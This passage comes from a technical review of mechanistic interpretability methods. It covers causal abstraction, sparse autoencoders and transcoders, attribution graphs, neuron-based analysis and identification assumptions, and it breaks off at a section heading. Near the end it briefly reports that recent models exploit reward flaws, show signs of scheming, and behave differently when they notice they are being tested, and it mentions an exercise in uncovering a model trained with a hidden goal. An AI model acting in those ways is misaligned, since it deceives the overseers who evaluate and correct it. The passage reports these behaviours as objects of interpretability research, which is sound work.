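Two true-or-false variables are enough for a price range, but a sentence requires a model to keep track of who did what to whom. If a model only added up one vector per word, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would have the same representation. A tensor product representation, an idea that long predates language models, avoids this by binding each word (the filler) to its grammatical position (the role). It multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. With a filler of (1, 2) and a role of (3, 1), the products are 3, 1, 6 and 2. The code for a sentence is the sum over all its pairs:

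$$h \approx W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for the $i$th filler and role, $\otimes$ is the multiplication just described, and "vec" arranges the products in a row. $W$ and $b$ are fitted to the network's activations. In this scheme, the subject of the sentence has no neuron or coordinate of its own.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this code on small recurrent networks and on language models. The recurrent networks copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When they replaced a network's entire hidden state with one built from the formula, the output was correct 99.97% of the time. In some of these networks, linear probes could not reliably read the number at every position, so judging the state's contents by the probes alone would have been misleading.

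For language models, they used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". Ordinary patching needs a second run, with "actor" in place of "linguist", to obtain the other activation. Zhang and McCoy calculated it from the first instead, by exchanging one binding for another:

$$h_{\text{actor}} \approx h_{\text{linguist}} - W\,\text{vec}\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

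They repeated the patching experiment with these calculated activations at every layer and token position. In OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher, and the average difference was at most 0.0014.

The near-perfect match is good evidence that a simple formula captures the part of the activation that matters for this behaviour, but weaker evidence for binding. Only the subject differs between the two prompts, so the formula removes one fixed vector for "linguist as subject" and adds another for "actor as subject". A model with an unrelated vector for every combination of word and role would pass the same test. The correlation also includes the many layers and positions where neither kind of patch has much effect. An exploratory experiment tests binding more directly. Zhang and McCoy left some word-role combinations out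 of the data used to fit the formula, and the formula still approximated the activations for them. However, all the sentences had a fixed structure, and the researchers chose the fillers and roles by hand.

### What happens without the restriction to rotations

Geiger and colleagues' definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, not just a rotation, because a network might store some variables in a non-linear form. The main objection to the whole approach is aimed at this generality.

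Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a small circuit that shows the difficulty. It solves hierarchical equality with two internal variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair of objects matches, and $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of the circuit compares the second pair by itself, but $D_1$ equals $D_2$ exactly when the second pair matches. If we define a variable $B_2$ that records whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$, the circuit appears to compare each pair and then compare the results. This translation is reversible, but it adds a step that the circuit doesn't perform separately.

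Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible in almost any network. If the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, under interchange interventions. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable. This holds for text and for digital images.
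2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights have this property with probability one, ignoring rounding. They found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to one of their small trained networks.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it. A language model with a large vocabulary might violate this in theory, but earlier work suggests that violations are rare in practice.
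4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The proof turns the map into a lookup table. Because every input has its own activation, the map can give each activation a code in which every coordinate identifies the input. Any variable of any algorithm can then be read from any coordinate. In the adder, a swap combines a coordinate that identifies (4, 5, 6) with others that identify (1, 2, 3). This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output 12, and the map is defined to return one of those. The network then outputs 12 as predicted, even if it never computed $a + b$. The same construction would also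 make the network appear to add $b + c$ first.

### How far the problem arises in practice

A proof that such a map exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On hierarchical equality, rotations worked well in the early layers of a small network and much less well in the third. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA in all three layers, so the variables no longer seemed to be located mainly in the early ones. The most complex maps exceeded 80% IIA even on an untrained network with random weights.

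In another experiment, the task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where each letter stands for whether a pair of objects matches. This can also be computed as "Q and (P or R)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first method internally and another to use the second, so they knew the right answer for each. With rotations, the correct method had a perfect IIA in the layer where it was trained, while the wrong one had an IIA of about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both methods had an almost perfect IIA in both networks, so a researcher using those maps could not have told which method a network had learned.

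They found the same problem in Pythia language models on the name-choosing task. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% IIA at every model size before the models had been trained, even on sentences that the maps had not seen. The untrained models could not do the task, so the maps must have been computing the answer themselves. When the map was a rotation, IIA in the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

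For one algorithm, which stores the first object and computes the answer from it, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly but never got above 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million, apparently because the lookup table in the proof was too complicated for it to learn at that scale. The danger for any particular search is therefore smaller than the theorem implies, although the other experiments show that it is real.

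### Restricting the map or demanding generalisation

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. This restriction has some independent justification, because the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix and so can easily use information that lies along a direction. The restriction also worked well in the experiments just described. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy. Their rotations also sometimes achieved a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

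The restriction can also miss real variables. Small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols can store each symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, and no rotation separates the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. That may be partly because many researchers have searched only with linear methods.

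One compromise would be to allow a more complex map only when it improves accuracy enough. Researchers took this approach with probes, using control tasks and other penalties for complexity, but did not agree on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex probe. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

In a different response, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it with an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. On their view, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, in the minimal sense that the map lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. Most such algorithms explain nothing, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in unexamined cases. For example, a child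 who has learned to compare shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm should also be able to compare arrows, if she can tell up arrows from down arrows. A map that works as a lookup table can't predict this because it has no entry for arrows.

Sutter and colleagues had already run a version of this test, training a map on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with another. Even complex maps now failed in the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia model, while in the trained model the non-linear map still scored 100% and the rotation did reasonably well. The earlier test sentences were also new, but they reused names from the training sentences, which was apparently enough to hide the problem. Held-out data is therefore a serious test only if it differs from the training data in a way that a lookup table can't handle.

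Generalisation won't always show which algorithm a network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once (2025)* found that several algorithms can fit the same network. Prediction alone may not distinguish them. The two methods for combining P, Q and R, for example, give the same answer on every possible input and differ only in what happens when someone changes an internal variable. Deciding between them requires an intervention, and its result depends on which maps the researcher allows.

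## The view that features or neurons are the right units

Distributed alignment search can only test an algorithm that a researcher has already thought of. Other researchers start without an algorithm in mind. They break a model's activity into small units, each of which ideally stands for one concept, and trace how these units affect one another on a given prompt. Since about 2023, most of them have used features that a second network learns from the model's activations, because they considered the model's own neurons too hard to interpret. Several papers from late 2026 argue that neurons are better units than the field had assumed.

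### Why researchers gave up on neurons

One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to understand. Anthropic (2023) studied a small one-layer model and concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalled how poor the scores were at the time. The median neuron got 0 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. About 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure used in a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI.

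Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated meanings polysemantic. Most of them attributed polysemanticity to superposition, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. For instance, both neurons in the adding network mixed two variables, but a rotation could separate these because there were only as many variables as neurons. Under superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so no rotation can separate them all. The researcher then needs more directions than there are neurons, and a way to tell which few are active on each input.

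### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns such a list. In its simplest form, it turns an activation $x$ into feature strengths $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are usually many times more features than dimensions in $x$, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

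$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Raising $\lambda$ makes the description of each activation shorter but less accurate. The objective does not depend on what the rest of the model does with the activation, so a feature could be a convenient way to describe the data without being a unit of the model's computation.

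The reconstruction errors can also make a model's predictions much worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually worsened its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit of features requires several autoencoders at once, which could worsen the predictions further.

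A transcoder has a similar structure but a different target. It receives the *input* of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's *output*, so its features can take the place of the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, trained a cross-layer version in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

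$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the stream, $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The training objective again combines accuracy and sparsity:

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

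Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds only slightly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly equals the number of active features.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use these features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model reached one output on one prompt. The procedure has six steps.

1. They replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. This replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of test cases, which left out tokens that the original had found easy.
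2. They correct the replacement model for the prompt under study. They add error terms, which are the differences between the real MLP outputs and the reconstructed ones. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they had in the original run. The output now matches the original exactly, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.
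3. They calculate the edges. With attention frozen, one feature affects the next through additions and fixed multiplications only. If $a_s$ is the strength of source feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct routes from $s$ to a later feature $t$, then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

   where $A_{s\to t}$ is the edge and $h_t$ is the value that feature $t$ compares with its threshold. The sum includes edges from the prompt's tokens and from the error terms.
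4. They prune the graph, which can have millions of edges, by keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. They group features with similar roles by hand.
6. They change some of the features in the *original* model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

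Researchers choose how much to prune a graph, and pruning more can lower its completeness score, which is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

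Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95. The graph shows several parallel paths. On one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of final digits, which promotes totals ending in 5. On the others, features for the two numbers' approximate sizes lead to features for a total of roughly 92. The paths meet at a feature for totals ending in 95.

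The features for pairs of digits are there because of a limit on what one step can compute. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one part from each number, so its values for different additions satisfy

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so no feature can detect "the total is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model needs an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations.

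To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole final-digit path but left the features for the approximate total mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the size path and left the final digit intact. The graph predicted which path each edit would disrupt but not which wrong answer would follow. The 98 ends in 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place, but suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

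Swapping features is a more demanding test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how the same model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of the other checks in these papers are weaker than they look, because the researchers hold the edited values fixed up to a chosen layer, so any feature before that layer has to respond as the graph shows. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's final output as the most important check. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and reported the result from the layer with the largest effect.

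They also ran broader tests, in which the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain. Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

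### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why any head attended to "Sally", presumably because it came after "Aunt". An older analysis of two-layer models did explain this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result is in some ways a step backwards.

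The same gap appears when the model has to choose the year World War II ended from three lettered options. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the token "B" in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The intervention tests can't fill the gap because they also hold the attention patterns at their original values. A feature that affects the answer mainly by redirecting attention will look unimportant in both the graph and the tests.

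Anthropic's harm-pressure study explained one attention pattern by splitting attention scores into pairs of features, but only for a narrow task. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trained separate transcoders for the queries and keys in GPT-2, each with roughly 10 to 20 active features per token, so that a graph could also include the features that determine where a head attends. Splitting scores this way makes the number of feature pairs a new problem, since every feature at the receiving position can interact with every feature at the source.

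### Whether the features belong to the model

Features tend to split as a dictionary grows. If dictionaries recovered the model's own units, a larger one should mostly add units that a smaller one had missed. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. A general feature can stop responding to some cases because narrower features cover them, so that a feature for American cities, for example, excludes New York and Los Angeles. In 2025, Leask and colleagues made the disagreement between dictionaries of different sizes a central objection to sparse autoencoders.

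Grouping features by hand makes the graphs readable, but it leaves the researcher to decide how broad a unit should be. Individual experiments can still be valid. For example, if suppressing a group of "Texas" features changes the answer as predicted, that result holds however finely the dictionary divides the concept of Texas. But the need to choose how broad a unit is undermines the claim that features are the model's basic parts.

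The type of dictionary can also change the apparent number of steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model strengthens the signal layer by layer.

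When GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", certain neurons were already known to promote years above the starting year and suppress those below it. As an independent check, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied the same task with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features trained on this model. The features it found were clearly relevant, and several responded to larger numbers in ordinary text. But the most influential one promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire had selected the features from a single prompt, which may explain why this second feature was so narrow, and a combination of features might still reproduce the comparison that each known neuron makes more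 directly.

A plausible label is also weak evidence by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites Heap and colleagues (2025) as evidence that sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions.) Text is itself structured, and even a random network gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find structure in those activations. Interpretability scores therefore need to be compared with scores from an untrained network, much as probes need Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

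### The case for neurons in 2026

Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In it, the image model InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination. He also attributes the model's confusing last layer to its design. When he changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In larger versions of the model, neurons for specific cars replaced a single neuron that covered many kinds of car in smaller versions.

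He attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related cases. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original sequence.

His estimate for language models depends on how modern neurons work. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second value, both calculated from the stream $x$:

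$$a = \text{SiLU}(g^{\top}x)\,(u^{\top}x)$$

SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, which shuts the gate. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. Because $a$ can be positive or negative, each neuron has two "poles", one that adds $w$ and one that subtracts it. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. He warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job. It is a rough estimate by someone arguing for the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence.

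Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though using random text for comparison made the task easier. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and put back activations that the judge had guessed from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that the test could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues still consider some neurons polysemantic.

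Another possible reason for the old verdict is that researchers mostly described neurons by the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the Jacobian lens to read the vector a neuron adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about a password cracker and about the author of a Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention John. The neuron promotes the name by subtracting its vector, so a study of its positive activations would also have missed the connection to John.

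Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This helps in tracing a computation, because researchers can then compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20 without learning a translation between the layers. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons' vectors steered a model about as well as trained methods did, but that neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

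Earlier comparisons had favoured features. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on all their measures, after setting every neuron below a certain activation to zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead used gradients to select the neurons that mattered for the task. They found that neurons gave circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. Ameisen and colleagues' selection by activation alone probably put neurons at a disadvantage, because a neuron can be highly active for reasons unrelated to the answer.

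### Larger models need more neurons per token

The result from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended the test to 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each had to keep on a token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rose about twentyfold:

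| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The original figure also left out a shared expert that processes every token. With this expert included, the model that Tigges and colleagues tested kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with 7.8% in the other experts alone. When all the neurons were ranked together, the share the model needed fell to 12%.

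These counts make it much harder to explain everything the model does on a token, but they are consistent with the finding that most neurons have one main function, since a model could use 286,000 neurons with clear meanings. Transcoders give shorter descriptions, with about 88 active features per token in the 18-layer model, but the replacement model built from them predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. The circuit for subject-verb agreement suggests that a particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons than the whole prediction.

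A small average loss can also hide large errors on rare inputs. Replying to Cammarata and Tigges, testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one reason for studying these mechanisms was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The weak activations that a model can do without on ordinary text might matter in those situations.

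### Interference weights

Even perfectly clear units would leave a problem in the connections between them. In principle, one could read these from the model's weights and obtain a description that holds for every prompt. The direct connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$, called a virtual weight, measures how far what $s$ writes to the stream overlaps with what $t$ reads:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

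The sum runs over the layers between them. When the stream has more features than dimensions, many of these overlaps can't be zero. In the earlier example of three colours in two dimensions, red is at $(1, 0)$ and green is at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. A unit that reads the red direction has a connection of $-\tfrac12$ to green. If red and green never occur together, this connection changes nothing, because the red unit would be at zero anyway whenever green is present. Someone reading the weights could still interpret it as a rule that green suppresses red.

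Connections of this sort, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs, which show only connections between features that are active on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter them out by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

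$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

For a feature that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list. It also discards real connections in which one feature consistently keeps another inactive, because the two features are never active together.

A more direct approach is to measure what each weight does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) breaks down a one-layer transformer into the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. It scores a weight's effectiveness by how much the weight changes the model's outputs, and its helpfulness by whether removing the weight makes the predictions worse or better. In the earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the model was trained to implement.

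The problem should affect neurons as well as learned features. A layer typically has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' read and write directions must overlap. Even if every neuron had one clear function, the network could therefore still have weights that nobody can read as a program.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year has shifted towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Examples include monitoring models' internal activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

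## Two standards for a causal claim: stated assumptions or practical success

Anthropic's shift is part of a wider disagreement about when a finding about a network's internals is good enough to rely on. Some researchers want a causal claim to come with a precise question, a list of assumptions and the rival explanations the evidence leaves open. Others judge a finding by whether it helps with a useful task whose result they can measure.

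### Estimands, equivalence classes and identifiability

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their claims in the terms of causal inference. One such term is the estimand, the quantity that would answer the researcher's question. "How much does this head matter for refusal?" is too vague to specify an estimand, because the answer depends on what she does to the head and on which prompts she uses. She could specify one by asking how much the average probability of refusal on a given set of prompts changes when she sets the head's output to zero.

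An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that we can't distinguish using the available evidence. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the class and a different value under hypotheses in other classes. Measuring it then shows which class contains the correct hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is correct.

Take again the network that adds three numbers, and suppose the researcher knows that one neuron holds the sum of two of them, but not which two. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input, she would see these outputs with and without an interchange intervention on that neuron:

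| What the neuron holds | No swap | Swap from (4, 5, 6) | Swap from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| $b + c$ | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| $a + c$ | 6 | 12 | 15 |

Ordinary runs and the swap from (4, 5, 6) don't distinguish the three hypotheses, but the output after a swap from (4, 7, 9) does. An output of 14 doesn't rule out every alternative, because the result would be the same if the neuron held twice $a + b$ and later layers halved it. The experiment therefore identifies the variable up to scale, which is enough for most purposes.

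For a sparse autoencoder, the alternatives that remain can matter a great deal. If $r$ is an encoder, $q$ a decoder and $m$ any reversible mixing of the features, then

$$\lVert x - q(r(x))\rVert^2 = \lVert x - q(m(m^{-1}(r(x))))\rVert^2$$

If an encoder mixes its features and the decoder undoes the mixing, the activations are reconstructed just as well as they would be without mixing. We therefore can't tell from good reconstruction whether one feature stands for speech and another for music, or whether each is a blend of the two. The sparsity penalty rules out many blends, but several sparse solutions may still score about the same.

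More varied data can narrow the choice. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that trains on pairs of texts differing in an unknown number of concepts. Under stated assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them. A researcher can learn from the proof what to check in her data before she trusts the result.

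### What activation patching has to assume

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind causal claims based on activation patching:

1. *Circuit completeness.* The components under study account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
2. *Pathway exclusivity.* The patch doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant.
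3. *Metric sufficiency.* The chosen measure, such as the logit difference, reflects the property that the researcher wants to explain.

A study needs these assumptions only if its claim goes far enough beyond the effects it measured. A researcher who reports that patching one head raised the logit difference by 2 on her prompts has measured that effect directly, whatever else the network contains. She needs all three assumptions to conclude that a set of heads is *the* way the model chooses a name.

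Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers offer validation in place of identification. A validation metric measures what happened under an intervention, whereas an identification assumption explains why that result supports one mechanism over its rivals. For example, the faithfulness scores in the name-choosing study couldn't be used to tell which of its two circuits better described the model.

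Lin and Liu's best example of a neglected assumption concerns sparse autoencoders. Several studies attributed behaviour to individual features, which assumes that the dictionary recovers the model's own units. Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Lin and Liu argue that the earlier studies could not hedge against this failure because they had never stated the assumption.

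Lin and Liu propose a rule for interpretability papers, modelled on economics. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to explain why, without the scheme, participants would have earned about as much as the comparison group. Under the proposed rule, the abstract would state whether the paper makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. A numbered section would list the assumptions, with the evidence for each. For every core assumption, the researchers would offer a test, an estimate of how the conclusion changes if the assumption is false, or a description of the result that would count against it. They would also discuss what remains of the conclusion if the assumptions fail.

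### Two audits and their limits

To show that such disclosure is rare, Lin and Liu audited 10 well-known papers and then a larger set of 30.

| | 10 papers | 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | One | Two |
| Material | Abstracts and searches of the main text | Titles, abstracts and publication details |
| Papers with a section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers using validation as causal support | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 to 26, depending on the coding rule |

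Six of the 10 papers discussed some assumptions but did not give them their own section. None included a test that, by Lin and Liu's criteria, could have refuted the causal claim, though three included sensitivity analyses. The two papers that clearly separated validation from identification were mainly critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu chose the 10 papers by hand and say the results are not an estimate for the whole field. Some of their coding is also debatable. For example, they recorded no such test for the name-choosing study, although its completeness check, which the circuit failed, looks very much like one.

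The audit of 30 papers is weaker than its size suggests. Lin and Liu treat as their most robust finding that no paper had a section dedicated to its assumptions, but the coders were unlikely to find such a section by reading abstracts. The coders also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed assumptions and 0.43 on whether it used validation as causal support. Lin and Liu attribute the low agreement to papers stating their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may be unclear too. The audits support the narrower conclusion that prominent papers seldom set out their assumptions in one place where a reader could check them.

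### Judging interpretability by useful tasks

Nanda, Engels and colleagues' post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains how Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction. The team gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks) go well. It now chooses a stepping-stone goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they notice they are being tested. Since nobody can study future models yet, the team measures progress on a proxy task, such as suppressing the same behaviour in a current model.

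The team tries simple methods on the task first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops something more complex only if these fail. One of its main examples is Anthropic's use of steering in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The steering was useful even though the researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model.

Nanda and colleagues give two main reasons for the change. Recent models behave in ways worth studying directly, such as exploiting flaws in how they are rewarded and showing signs of scheming. Progress in reverse-engineering had also been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still had large reconstruction errors, self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret, and most methods struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools.

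The team also chose to use proxy tasks because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 researching them and found designs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity. But nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what they could do with a smaller one. Tests on tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model has information about a particular person or place. The team kept using them for that purpose but gave the research a lower priority.

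A proxy task can also test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. A falsifiable prediction from a proposed mechanism can also serve as a test. Nanda and colleagues want people to judge reverse-engineering by what it achieves on such tasks, not to abandon it altogether.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

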